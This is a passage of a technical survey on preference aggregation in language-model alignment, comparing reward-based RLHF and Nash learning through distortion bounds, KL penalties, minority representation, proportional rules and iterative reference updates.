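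Collecting several comparisons from each person could help, since a rule might be able to use the fact that the same people keep choosing a. But reward-based training and Nash training use only P, which omits this information, so the bound applies to them however many comparisons each person makes. Halpern and colleagues describe work showing that, under some structural conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the mix of types in the population. They add that how long an annotator takes to decide can also indicate the intensity of a preference.

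### From votes back to utilities

The upper bounds rest on an inequality that limits how badly votes can misrepresent utilities. Write s = σ(η) − 1/2, which is 0.493 at η = 5. Then for any two responses,

P(y ≻ z) − 1/2 ≤ (η/4) · U(y) − s · U(z)

To prove the inequality, take one person and let t = u(y) − u(z). When t is positive, the curve σ(ηt) bends downwards, so it lies below its tangent at zero, and σ(ηt) − 1/2 is at most (η/4) · t. When t is negative, the curve bends upwards, so it lies below the straight line between its points at t = −1 and t = 0, and σ(ηt) − 1/2 is at most s · t. Since s is at most η/4 and utilities are never negative, both bounds are at most (η/4) · u(y) − s · u(z). Averaging over people gives the inequality.

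If y at least ties with z, the left side is nonnegative, so U(z) is at most (η/4)/s = C(η) times U(y). A response that wins or ties a vote can therefore have lower average utility than its opponent, but by a factor of at most C(η), which the tied example approaches.

### Nash training attains the bound

The guarantee for Nash training follows in two lines. Let both players choose any policy within the budget, and let π be an equilibrium policy. The game is symmetric, so π gets at least half the votes against every policy within the budget, including π*. Averaging the inequality over the responses of both policies gives

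0 ≤ P(π ≻ π*) − 1/2 ≤ (η/4) · U(π) − s · U(π*)

and so U(π*)/U(π) ≤ C(η). No rule can guarantee less, so Nash training is optimal by this measure.

The proof works for any reference, any budget and any comparison distribution that covers all the pairs, because it uses only P and the fact that π* was a permitted opponent. It also holds under other limits on the policy's distance from the reference, as long as mixtures of permitted policies are also permitted. With finite data, the guarantee weakens by an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of people, or more slowly if annotators rarely see some responses.

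Gölz and colleagues illustrate the bound with people who pick a response worth 0 over one worth 1 in 1% of cases. This corresponds to an η of about 4.6 and a distortion of at most 2.34, which they consider reasonable for a worst case. The guarantee gets weaker as people choose more consistently, because consistent choices contain less information about how strongly people prefer one response to another. With perfectly consistent voters, like the five in the example, there is no guarantee.

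### Reward-based training without a limit on KL

When the budget allows every policy, reward-based training always gives the Borda winner, which we can call w. Write U(D) for the average utility of responses drawn from D, and y* for the response with the highest average utility. Applying the inequality to both Borda scores gives

Borda(w) − 1/2 ≤ (η/4) · U(w) − s · U(D)

Borda(y*) − 1/2 ≥ s · U(y*) − (η/4) · U(D)

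The Borda scores average one half over D, and w has the highest score, so Borda(w) is at least one half. The upper line then implies that U(D) ≤ C(η) · U(w). Combining this with Borda(w) ≥ Borda(y*) gives U(y*) ≤ C(η)² · U(w). The factor C(η) appears twice because Borda's method compares w with y* only through their common opponents.

This double loss can partly happen. In an example by Gölz and colleagues with three responses and η = 5, a has 1.4 times the average utility of b but only ties with it, and b has 2.5 times the average utility of c but narrowly loses to it. If b appears in almost every comparison, c wins, although a has 3.5 times its average utility. People would narrowly prefer a to c, but they hardly ever see that pair.

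The next table evaluates the bounds for several values of η.

| η | Chance of picking a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | Nash training | Borda winner, at least | Borda winner, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 8.0 | 25 |

For large η, Nash training's distortion is about η/2, while the Borda winner's lies between about η and η²/4.

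These figures assume that D draws the two responses in a pair independently. If D instead heavily favors certain pairings, the loss from reward-based training has no limit. Suppose that three equal groups all value one response at 1/3, and that η = 5. A new response is worth 0 to one group and 0.488 to the other two. Its average utility is lower (0.325 compared with 0.333), but it wins 50.9% of comparisons with the old one. Repeating this change, each time lowering the best-off group's utility and raising that of the other two, gives a chain in which every response narrowly beats the one before and average utility falls towards zero. If annotators see almost only neighboring pairs, the fitted rewards rise all along the chain, and training selects the last response, which has the lowest average utility.

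Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard of language models, fits the same Bradley-Terry model to users' pairwise votes. Gölz and colleagues note that it deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often, so its pairings are not independent draws either.

### Spending a limited budget badly

With a limit on KL divergence, the sizes of the rewards matter as well as their order, because they determine which departures from the reference justify the added divergence. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) notes that, for utilities in general, two functions that rank all responses alike lead to the same policies without the penalty but usually to different ones with it. A limit can also rule out the best response, leaving a choice between two others whose rewards are badly wrong.

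Gölz and colleagues use this second possibility to prove that the distortion of reward-based training can grow exponentially in η. Their construction has three responses and two groups. The table shows the calculation for η = 10, where the minority is about one person in 2,200.

| Response | Utility to the minority | Utility to the majority | Average utility | Share of votes against c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
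| a | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.035% |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0.00045 | 0.050% |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0.9995 | 50% |

Almost everyone prefers c to both a and b. But b wins slightly more often against c than a does, because the tiny minority reliably votes for b, while the majority rarely votes for a over c by mistake. Head to head, a beats b with 73% of the votes.

Now suppose that c makes up 99.98% of the comparison distribution, and a and b make up 0.01% each. The Borda scores of a and b then depend mostly on how they do against c, so b gets the higher score, and its fitted reward exceeds a's by 0.22. b ranks above a only if c is at least 3,100 times as common in the comparisons as a or b.

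Without a limit on KL, reward-based training would lose no utility, because c has both the highest reward and the highest utility. But suppose the reference policy gives a and b a probability of almost exactly one half each, and c almost no probability. A KL budget of log 2 is then enough to move all the probability to a or to b, but not enough to give c a meaningful share. Reward-based training chooses b, while the best policy within the budget chooses a, whose average utility is about 220 times as high. Nash training also chooses a when the penalty is small, because it relies on the direct comparison between a and b.

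The construction needs D and π_ref to differ greatly. If annotators had compared responses drawn from the reference, they would have seen almost only a and b, and a would have received the higher reward. The reference must also make c extremely rare. At τ = 0.02, the fitted rewards multiply the odds of c against b by e^383, so even if c had a reference probability of 10^−165, the trained model would mostly produce c, and nearly everyone would get their favorite response. A single long text can easily be that improbable, but a recommendation that a model can phrase in many ways almost never is, so the exponential loss is a poor guide to how badly training will choose between recommendations.

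### A budget or a penalty

Developers normally use a divergence penalty rather than a budget, but the two formulations produce the same policies. Suppose a policy π maximizes average reward minus τ times its divergence from the reference. No policy with equal or smaller divergence can have a higher average reward, because its penalized total would then be higher than π's. So π is also the best policy within a budget equal to its own divergence. The same conclusion holds for Nash training, because the inequality for rivals in the section on the regularized equilibrium implies that only a policy further from the reference can win a majority against π_τ.

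In the other direction, take the best policy for a given budget. Standard results on constrained optimization say that the limit acts like a price per unit of divergence, at which the player would choose to spend exactly the budget. That price is τ, and it is zero if the limit does not bind. In the game, hold the opponent at the equilibrium policy to find the price. The game is symmetric, so the same price works for both players. (Gölz and colleagues apply the penalty to the margin 2P − 1, so their coefficient for Nash training is twice the τ used here.)

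The divergence budget that corresponds to a given penalty τ depends on the votes. With two responses, a neutral reference and τ = 0.1, Nash training moves the policy to a divergence of 0.11 from the reference when 60% of people prefer one response, and 0.60 when 90% do. A developer who fixes τ therefore does not know in advance how far the policy will move, and the same τ gives different budgets for different prompts.

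Because of the equivalence, the guarantee also holds for the penalized game. The average utility of π_τ is at least 1/C(η) of the highest average utility of any policy no further from the reference than π_τ.

### What the benchmark leaves out

That last condition hides any loss caused by the reference itself. Suppose η = 5, everyone values a at 1 and b at 0, and the reference gives a a probability of only 1%. Then a wins 99.3% of the votes, and the table shows the results of Nash training.

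| τ | Average utility of the policy | Best average utility at the same divergence | Best average utility of any policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 1 |

Training looks perfect in every row, because the only way to give *a* more often is to move further from the reference. But at τ = 1, people get less than a sixtieth of the utility they could have had, even though their votes were nearly unanimous.

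Gölz and colleagues recognized a version of this problem and fixed the budget in advance, because a benchmark that depends on the policy's own divergence would give a perfect score to a method that always returns the reference. But the guarantee for the penalized game uses such a benchmark. It limits the utility lost relative to policies that stay as close to the reference as the trained policy does, but not the utility lost by staying that close. At large τ, policies that ignore the votes satisfy it.

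The same example shows why the comparison is made at equal budgets rather than at equal τ. At τ = 1, reward-based training raises the probability of *a* to 60%, while under Nash training it reaches 1.6%. Much of that gap arises because fitted rewards and vote shares are on different scales.

Ratios also depend on what counts as zero utility. In the tied example, a was worth 0.199 on average and b 0.080, a ratio of 2.5. Suppose instead that the worst response is worth 0.5 to everyone, differences between responses are half as large, and η doubles to 10. People then choose exactly as before, but the averages become 0.60 and 0.54, a ratio of only 1.1. Distortion is therefore most informative when a bad answer is worth about the same as no answer.

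### How much of the loss is due to mismatch?

Gölz and colleagues left open how reward-based training performs when D and π_ref are the same. Haghtalab, one of those colleagues, returned to the question with Oko, Ulichney and others in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026). They argue that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the two distributions and is not inherent to RLHF.

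Oko and colleagues study reward-based training with *clipping*, which cuts off rewards outside a fixed range. Let B be an upper bound on the log of the ratio between a response's probabilities under D and π_ref. The bounds on distortion depend on the strength of the KL regularization. In a regime they describe as representative, they prove upper and lower bounds showing that distortion is proportional to η · B, up to logarithmic factors. When D and π_ref are the same, distortion is at most proportional to η. No rule can improve on that by more than a constant factor, so reward-based training then matches Nash training up to a constant factor.

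The two papers are compatible. In the example with η = 10, c had 99.98% of the comparison distribution and less than 10^−165 of the reference, so B was at least 380. Clipping may also matter, because the fitted rewards of a and b are both more than 7 below c's. If the permitted range is narrower than that, clipping makes them equal, and training no longer favors b over a.

According to a lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, some loss is unavoidable when the distributions differ, but it is relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Extreme mismatches may be common for whole responses. Ye and colleagues measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two Gemma models, so the two models' log-probabilities for some responses differ by at least that much. If one of those models wrote the responses for annotators and the other served as the reference, B would be at least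 456, and a bound proportional to η · B would guarantee almost nothing. B could be far smaller if one counted recommendations instead of wordings, for the same reason that the exponential example is implausible for recommendations.

The result gives developers who use reward-based training a reason to collect comparisons between the reference model's own responses. This conflicts with the earlier suggestion that people or other models write some of the responses, so that the reference model does not also set the agenda. Nash training avoids the conflict in the tabular setting, where its guarantee holds for any D that covers all pairs.

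## What happens to minority views?

The KL penalty keeps a trained policy random, so people in the minority may still see their preferred response some of the time, but how often may have little to do with the size of the minority. Suppose a and b are the only responses and 60% of people prefer a. The table gives the share of the policy's responses that are a.

| Reference probability of a | τ | Reward-based training | Nash training |
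|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 98% | 73% |
| 90% | 1 | 93% | 91% |
| 10% | 1 | 14% | 11% |

Only reward-based training in the first row matches the population's preferences. In the second row, the smaller τ reduces b to 2% of the answers, although 40% of people prefer it. In the last row, b has the same 40% support but makes up 86% of the answers. Most of the variety in the last two rows comes from the reference model. When the reference model gives answer a 90% of the time and τ = 1, reward-based training produces answer a 93% of the time if 60% of people prefer it, and 86% of the time if only 40% do.

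### Preference collapse

In their 2024 paper on algorithmic bias, Xiao and colleagues use the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case, in which a model gives almost no weight to a minority's preferences. They cite Santurkar and colleagues, who found that language models often put more than 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion. Earlier researchers attributed this to the reward model, either because one score per response can't express varied preferences or because it had overfitted scarce data. Xiao and colleagues argue that even a perfect reward model would not help, because the training objective also includes the reference model's probabilities.

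The KL penalty is only part of the cause, though. Xiao and colleagues themselves point out that the collapse is complete without any penalty. The penalty's entropy term counteracts the collapse, while the reference model's log-probabilities introduce the bias.

A small τ is a separate cause, as the second row of the table shows. Xiao and colleagues discuss this in an appendix and say that τ may also help by correcting a reward model whose scores are on the wrong scale.

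### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues then asked which penalty would make the policy reproduce people's preferences. Their target is

π(y) = e^{r(y)} / Σ_z e^{r(z)}

With two responses, this is the vote share. With more, it is the share of people who would pick y from the whole list, if choices from longer lists follow the same pattern as choices from pairs (the Plackett-Luce model).

Let R be an unknown function of a response's probability, and suppose training maximizes

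Σ_y π(y) · [r(y) + R(π(y))]

At the maximum, r(y) + R(π(y)) + π(y) · R′(π(y)) must be the same for every response. If the maximum is also the target policy, then r(y) equals log π(y) plus a constant. Writing p for π(y) and substituting gives

R(p) + p · R′(p) = −log p + constant

The left side is the derivative of p · R(p), so integrating and dividing by p gives

R(p) = −log p + C₁ + C₂/p

The constants have no effect, because C₁ adds the same amount to every policy's total, and so does C₂/p once it is multiplied by p and summed. The remaining term is the policy's entropy, with a weight of exactly one. Xiao and colleagues call this *preference matching*. They also show that even if R can vary between responses, the KL penalty is outside the permitted family unless the reference is uniform and τ = 1.

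Preference matching reflects voters' preferences only as well as the Plackett-Luce model describes them. In the running example, three of the five voters rank a first and two rank b first, so a policy that followed first choices would give a 60%, b 40% and the clumsy response c nothing. With rewards fitted to these voters under uniform sampling, preference matching instead gives a 38%, b 51% and c 11%, so the majority's favorite gets the second-largest share.

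Rewordings also distort the result. Preference matching amounts to using a uniform reference policy, so an answer gets extra weight for each of its wordings on the list.

Pure preference matching made a small model write gibberish, so Xiao and colleagues tested a conditional version that keeps the KL penalty for text that is improbable under the reference model. They split the 112,000 training examples of a public preference dataset, using 20% for initial fine-tuning, 40% for the reward model and 40% for reinforcement learning. They measured the match as the KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities for two generated responses and those implied by the rewards.

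| Model | Ordinary RLHF | Conditional preference matching |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.16 | 0.68 |

The 29% and 41% improvements come from the most favorable of three reward scales for each model. On the least favorable scale, the best improvements were 13% and 19%.

Even the improved figures show a large mismatch. A policy would have a divergence of 1.57 if it always gave a response that, according to the rewards, should appear 21% of the time. Average answers from Llama-2-7B also grew from 108 to 254 tokens in the setting shown. Although the method was derived from an entropy bonus, it produced less varied text than ordinary RLHF, with lower entropy in every setting. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the conditional version concentrates the policy on responses above its probability threshold.

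The experiments used models from 2022 and 2023 and compared the policy with a reward model rather than with people. Xiao and colleagues left a DPO version to later work. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, a later paper from the same group, proposed an axiom requiring a policy to reproduce each group's preferences in proportion to the group's size, but Kim and colleagues point out that the paper gives no algorithm that satisfies it.

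### When Nash training mixes responses

Nash training can give several responses even without a penalty. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) showed that if no pair is exactly tied, the equilibrium is a single response if and only if there is a Condorcet winner. One direction holds because if the policy always gives y and some z beats y, the other player can gain by switching to z. When the policy mixes responses, it uses at least three.

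The mixing comes from cycles among majorities and does not depend on the size of a minority, although Liu and colleagues present it as a way to preserve minority preferences without regularization. If 51% of people rank a first, the maximal lottery always picks a, whatever the other 49% prefer. In the 23-voter cycle, 35% of voters rank x first, 39% rank y first and 26% rank z first, but the lottery gives x 27% of the answers, y 64% and z 9%.

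To find out how often mixing occurs, Liu and colleagues study random electorates. In their *Luce model*, each response has a weight, and each person builds a ranking by repeatedly drawing from the remaining responses in proportion to weight. With at least three labelers and weights within fixed bounds, the chance of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses n grows. The chance of a Condorcet winner falls towards zero, roughly as 1/√n with three labelers and as 1/n with any even number. (These rates ignore constants and logarithmic factors.)

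They conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences and that Nash training will usually mix responses. However, this result depends on having few labelers for a very long list of responses. Under the Luce model, a random person ranks response i above response j with probability λ_i/(λ_i + λ_j), where λ_i is the weight of response i. This is the Bradley-Terry model with rewards log λ, so the population as a whole has no cycle, and the response with the largest weight is the Condorcet winner if no other ties with it. The cycles arise because a handful of labelers can't accurately represent the population on so many pairs. They disappear if the list stays fixed and the number of labelers grows. Real populations may have cycles of their own, but these theorems don't establish how often.

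*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a different payoff would do better, using Ψ(P(y ≻ z)), where Ψ can be almost any function. The game always selects a Condorcet winner if and only if every losing vote share gives a lower Ψ than a tie does, and every winning share gives a Ψ at least as high as a tie does. A learned preference model can therefore misjudge the margins without changing the winner, as long as it gets the majority right for every pair of responses.

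Shi and colleagues also characterize when the equilibrium stays within the *Smith set*, the smallest group of responses whose members all beat every response outside it. If Ψ is continuous at 1/2, this also requires that Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) always equal 2Ψ(1/2). They warn that several preference models in use do not guarantee this balance, because the probabilities they predict for a pair of responses in its two orders need not add up to one. Staying within the Smith set does not protect minorities, though. A response that 49% of people rank first and 51% rank last loses every pairwise contest, so it falls outside the set.

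No smooth, learnable function of the pairwise preferences can guarantee proportional representation, in the sense of a unique equilibrium that matches a target policy such as e^{r(y)}/Σ_z e^{r(z)}, even if the Bradley-Terry model holds.

This theorem does not apply to a game with a penalty, because the penalty adds a payoff term that depends on the policy itself. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, the log-odds version of the game reduces to reward-based training. With a uniform reference and τ = 1, the game's unique equilibrium is therefore the preference-matching policy.

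With the usual payoff in votes, a response's share of the answers approximately matches its support. For two responses, a neutral reference and τ = 0.25, a response with 60% support gets 60% of the answers, one with 80% gets 77%, and one with 95% gets 86%. A response with unanimous support gets only 88%. The other 12% of the answers go to a response that nobody prefers, because entropy spreads probability over responses whether or not anyone supports them. In the 23-voter cycle, a uniform policy that ignores the votes is closer to the first-choice shares than the maximal lottery is.

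### A rule built for proportionality

Kim and colleagues start from w(y), the share of people who rank response y first. Their axiom, *population-proportional alignment*, requires π(y) ≥ α · w(y) for every response y, where α is positive and may depend on the electorate. An α of 1 means perfect proportionality.

Only random dictatorship, which adopts a random person's favorite response, always achieves an α of 1, and no method can implement it from pairwise comparisons alone. Kim and colleagues also bound how close such a method can come. Suppose all pairs among M responses are tied. The safest policy gives each response a probability of 1/M. But half the population might rank one response first and the other half rank it last. That response's proper share would then be 1/2, so a probability of 1/M is only 2/M of its proper share. No method that uses only pairwise comparisons can therefore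 guarantee an α above 2/M for every electorate.

An example with two responses, a and b, is enough to prove the conflict with Condorcet consistency. If 60% of people prefer a, Condorcet consistency requires always giving a. Response b then has zero probability even though 40% of people rank it first, so no positive α is possible.

The proof uses the requirement that the winner get probability one. Training with a KL penalty leaves some probability on every response that somebody ranks first, provided the reference can produce it, so α is positive, though it can be very small. In the 60–40 case with a neutral reference and τ = 0.1, the minority gets 67% of its proper share under Nash training and 4% under reward-based training.

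Kim and colleagues' own rule uses each response's worst result against any rival:

u(y) = min_z P(y ≻ z)

Everyone who ranks y first prefers it to every other response, so w(y) can't exceed u(y). The rule gives each response y a probability proportional to u(y), which guarantees an α of at least 1/Σ_z u(z). A developer can compute this guarantee from P without knowing anyone's ranking.

For the five voters, u is 0.6 for a, 0.4 for b and 0 for c, so the policy equals the first-choice shares. For the 23 voters, the rule gives 28% to x, 38% to y and 34% to z, with a guaranteed α of 0.79.

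Rewordings distort this rule too. If 60% of people prefer a to b, adding an exact duplicate of b lowers a's share from 60% to 43%, because b and its duplicate each have a u of 0.4. To prevent this, a developer would have to group equivalent answers before applying the rule.

To move between proportionality and majority rule, Kim and colleagues use

π(y) ∝ u(y) · e^{κ·u(y)}

(κ is β in the paper's notation.) At κ = 0, the formula gives the proportional rule. As κ grows, the policy concentrates on the response with the best worst-case result, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one. The formula has the same form as reward-based training, with u as the reward, 1/κ as the KL coefficient and the proportional policy as the reference. The compromise therefore keeps the KL penalty but replaces the pretrained model with a reference estimated from people's votes.

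The first test of the rule used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies, with 100,000 comparisons drawn in each of 50 runs. The win rate is measured against a movie picked at random.

| Method | Win rate | α |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional rule (κ = 0) | 60% | 0.49 |
| Very large κ | 78% | 0 |
| RLHF without a penalty | 78% | 0 |
| Nash training without a penalty | 77% | 0 |

We can't learn much about regularized training from the comparison, because any method that always recommends one movie has an α of zero unless everyone has the same favorite.

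Kim and colleagues used DPO, which does include the KL penalty, as the baseline in their language-model experiments. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on questions about favorite colors, with ten possible answers and 1,000 simulated people. DPO won 86% of comparisons against the original model, with an α that rounds to zero. The proportional rule won 62% with an α of 0.09, so even it left some color with less than a tenth of its share.

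Kim and colleagues also trained on 52,000 general instructions, with two simulated groups making up 80% and 20% of the population. When the groups preferred different writing styles, α was 0.50 for the proportional rule and 0.38 for DPO. When they preferred different levels of expertise, α was 0.14 for the proportional rule and 0.13 for DPO. GPT-4.1 classified the answers by group, which the researchers say added noise.

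### Should a minority get a share of the answers?

Xiao and colleagues call for preference matching only where the answer depends on opinion, because some questions have a correct answer. If 10% of annotators prefer a wrong drug dose, nobody gains from a model that recommends it 10% of the time.

Majority rule also satisfies more people on matters of opinion. Suppose that users resemble the annotators and each wants the answer they would have voted for. When 60% prefer a, always giving a satisfies 60% of users, while proportional answers satisfy 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. The loss is never more than 12.5 percentage points, which it reaches at a 75% majority. (Counting satisfied users ignores how strongly they feel, as votes do.)

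The case for proportionality is stronger when the same people keep losing. Someone outvoted on one question may be in the majority on the next, but members of a religious minority could be outvoted on every question that touches their religion, across millions of conversations. Liu and colleagues worry about fairness in this situation, where prompts ask for opinions and the model repeats one view.

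Still, each user normally sees one answer, drawn without regard to their own view. If answers are proportional and 40% of people hold the minority view, every user has a 40% chance of getting the minority's answer. The minority is represented in the total output, but its members are no more likely than anyone else to see its answer. In a parliament with proportional seats, members can also argue with one another and bargain across issues, which is not possible with independent draws from a model.

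Kim and colleagues cite Sorensen and colleagues, who distinguish three kinds of pluralism. A model can match the population's distribution of views, adapt to a particular user, or present the range of reasonable views in a single answer. An answer that presents a range of views is another response on the list, but rules based on first choices can undervalue it.

Suppose 45% of people rank "lend it" first, 45% rank "don't lend it" first, and both groups' second choice is a balanced answer that sets out both sides. The remaining 10% rank the balanced answer first and split evenly on which of the other two comes second. The balanced answer then beats each of the other two by 55% to 45%. The table assumes a uniform reference and uniform D.

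| Rule | Balanced answer | Each one-sided answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 10% | 45% |
| Kim and colleagues' proportional rule | 38% | 31% |
| Preference matching | 38% | 31% |
| Nash training, τ = 0.1 | 45% | 27% |
| Reward-based training, τ = 0.1 | 79% | 11% |
| Borda or the maximal lottery, no penalty | 100% | 0% |

Under random dictatorship, which is perfectly proportional, the 90% of users who take a side get their last choice 45% of the time, whereas they never get it if the model always gives the balanced answer.

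## What if the reference moves or the penalty changes?

Developers often train in rounds, and they can penalize departures from the latest model instead of the original one. They can also replace KL divergence with another measure of distance, or drop the penalty altogether. Each choice changes how much the starting model influences the final one.

### When each round's output becomes the next reference

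Let π_0 be the first model, and suppose each round of Nash training uses the previous round's output as its reference:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · e^{P(y ≻ π_{t+1})/τ}

Taking logarithms and adding up T rounds gives

log π_T(y) = log π_0(y) + (1/τ) · Σ_{t=1}^{T} P(y ≻ π_t) + constant

The votes accumulate over the rounds while the first model counts only once, so after T rounds its weight relative to the votes has fallen by a factor of T. With two responses, T rounds at τ give the same result as one round at τ/T. If the first model favors b by 99 to 1 and τ = 0.1, a needs a 96% majority to overtake b in one round but only 55% in ten. The limit on how much one of n ballots can change the result also rises, from 1/(nτ) to T/(nτ).

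With more responses, the result also depends on the opponents. The table shows how the probability of a, the five voters' Condorcet winner, changes when starting from a uniform model at τ = 0.1. In the identity version, developers can keep drawing opponents uniformly or draw them from the latest model.

| Round | Identity, uniform opponents | Identity, latest model as opponent | Nash training |
|---|---|---|---|
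| 1 | 33% | 33% | 64% |
| 2 | 21% | 55% | 83% |
| 3 | 12% | 77% | 93% |
| 5 | 3% | 96% | 99% |

With uniform opponents, more rounds only push the policy further towards b, the Borda winner. Once the opponents are drawn from the latest model, the clumsy response c soon disappears from the comparisons and b loses its lead. In this example, collecting fresh comparisons is therefore enough to change the result from the Borda winner to the Condorcet winner.

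Fresh comparisons work less well when majorities cycle. The identity version with updated opponents is the classical multiplicative weights algorithm. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) points out that the average of the algorithm's policies converges to a maximal lottery, but the latest policy diverges. The paper's own method is the Nash update above, which solves a regularized game completely before moving the reference. It adapts the *proximal-point method* from optimization theory, which approaches a hard problem through a series of regularized ones.

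To see why it works, take the earlier inequality saying that the regularized equilibrium is at least as close to the reference as any maximal lottery p. With π_t as the reference, it becomes

KL(p ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ KL(p ‖ π_t) − KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t)

Every round that changes the policy therefore brings it closer to p. Liu and colleagues prove that the latest policy converges to an unregularized equilibrium for any fixed τ > 0, provided some equilibrium uses every response the first model can produce. A strict Condorcet winner violates that condition, because the only equilibrium then uses a single response, but convergence still holds. The winner gains in every round, and if it gets at least 1/2 + δ of the votes against every rival,

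π_T(a) ≥ 1 − (τ/(Tδ)) · log(1/π_0(a))

This is the earlier bound for a fixed reference with τ/T in place of τ.

The first model affects the result in two ways, however many rounds follow. If responses a and b always win the same votes, the ratio of their probabilities stays as the first model set it. A response that starts with zero probability stays at zero, so the limit is a maximal lottery among the responses the first model could produce.

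### A fixed anchor and a moving one

Moving the reference removes the protection that a fixed one was supposed to provide. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original penalty and adds a second one, with coefficient τ/s, for departing from the previous round's policy. The two references act as a single reference equal to their weighted geometric mean, as in the earlier discussion of several references.

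When the policy stops changing, the second penalty has no effect, and what remains is the regularized equilibrium π_τ for the original reference. If every round is solved exactly,

KL(π_τ ‖ π_k) ≤ (1 + s/2)^{−k} · KL(π_τ ‖ π_0)

With s = 1, twelve rounds bring the divergence below 1% of its initial value. A larger s needs fewer rounds but makes each one harder to solve. Despite their similar names and methods, this algorithm and *COMAL* compute different voting rules, because this algorithm keeps the original model's full weight in the vote while *COMAL* gradually reduces it.

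For language models, Tiapkin and colleagues replace the previous round's policy with a running average of the model's weights. They trained a four-billion-parameter Gemma model and used a larger Gemma model to judge the results. Their version won 56% of comparisons against an online form of IPO, which differs mainly in having no moving anchor, and 53% against online DPO.

### When selection repeats without an anchor

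Models also learn from text that earlier models wrote and people chose to keep. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) studies this loop with two parties. A model's Owner selects outputs for training, and the Public then selects what to share from the new model's outputs. Each party draws a pool of outputs and picks y from it with probability proportional to e^{r(y)}, where r is that party's own reward. In a large pool, each selection multiplies the odds of y against z by e^{r(y) − r(z)}, as reward-based training does at τ = 1 with a moving reference.

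If the two parties have the same favorites, only those survive, and they keep their initial proportions. If their favorites partly overlap, only the shared ones survive. Falahati and colleagues conclude that if there is no overlap, the Owner's favorites survive and the Public only chooses among them.

That last result depends on how the Public's selections enter the next round. Suppose x is worth 1 to the Owner and 0 to the Public, and z is worth 0.9 to both. If the next round starts from what the Public selected, each full round multiplies the odds of z against x by e^{−0.1} · e^{0.9}, about 2.2. Over repeated rounds, z displaces x, although x is the Owner's favorite.

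Their impossibility theorem says that when the parties' sets of favorites differ, no such process can have all three of these properties:

- content that only one party ranks first keeps some probability, for each party
- exchanging the two parties' rewards leaves the outcome unchanged
- the outcome doesn't depend on the initial distribution.

Falahati and colleagues present this as a choice of which property to sacrifice, but their own convergence results leave less choice because they rule out the first property in every case. A fixed KL penalty does offer a choice. If Nash training counts the Owner and the Public as two equal voters, every response the reference can produce keeps some probability and neither voter has an advantage, but the outcome depends on the reference.

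### Other ways to measure distance

Write z(y) for the boost π(y)/π_ref(y). Many penalties have the form τ · Σ_y π_ref(y) · f(z(y)), where f is convex and f(1) = 0. Statisticians call these *f-divergences*. If u(y) is the reward of y, or its votes P(y ≻ π) in Nash training, the best policy satisfies

f′(z(y)) = u(y)/τ + constant

for every response it uses. So all these penalties boost responses in the same order as u, but by different amounts. The usual penalty is *reverse* KL, as opposed to forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π). The chi-squared divergence averages the squared distance of the boosts from 1. In the table, c is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one.

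| Penalty | f(z) | Boost | Limits on the boost in Nash training, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | z · log z | proportional to e^{u(y)/τ} | 1/22,000 to 22,000 |
| Forward KL | −log z | τ/(c − u(y)) | 1/11, with no upper limit |
| Chi-squared | (z − 1)²/2 | 1 + (u(y) − c)/τ, or zero if that is negative | 0 to 11 |

The penalties differ most on responses that are unlikely under the reference. Suppose a and b are the only responses, and everyone prefers a to b. The next table gives a's final probability under Nash training at τ = 0.1.

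| Reference probability of a | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 82% | 55% |
| 1% | 60% | 80% | 6% |
| One in a million | 0.015% | 80% | 0.0006% |

Forward KL penalizes the policy for dropping responses that the reference gives, which is why b keeps about 20% here with no votes, but it hardly penalizes adopting a response that the reference never gives. It is the only one of the three penalties under which a response with zero reference probability can return, and gibberish can enter the same way. Chi-squared suppresses unlikely responses much more strongly than the usual penalty and sometimes removes a response that the reference allows.

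Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that this firmness is what training on a fixed dataset needs. Suppose the comparisons come from the reference model, and let e(y) be the reward model's error on response y. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_{y∼π}|e(y)| ≤ √( E_{y∼π_ref}[e(y)²] · E_{y∼π_ref}[z(y)²] )

The last factor equals one plus twice the chi-squared divergence, so that divergence limits how much a small error on the reference's responses can grow on the policy's. KL divergence gives no comparable limit. Their algorithm changes one line of DPO and combines the chi-squared and KL penalties so that no response's probability drops to exactly zero. In social choice terms, they give the reference's ballot more weight because they distrust the count of the other ballots.

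### Which guarantees depend on KL

Most of the earlier guarantees for Nash training still hold if the penalty changes. The proof of population consistency, for example, doesn't use KL. If π is the best reply to itself in two groups, it maximizes the penalized votes in each, so it also maximizes any weighted average of them.

| Property of Nash training | What it requires of the penalty |
|---|---|
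| Exactly one equilibrium, and population consistency | strict convexity |
| A rival needs a larger penalty to win a majority, and the distortion bound | convexity |
| As τ falls, the reference breaks ties | strict convexity, with closeness measured by the same penalty |
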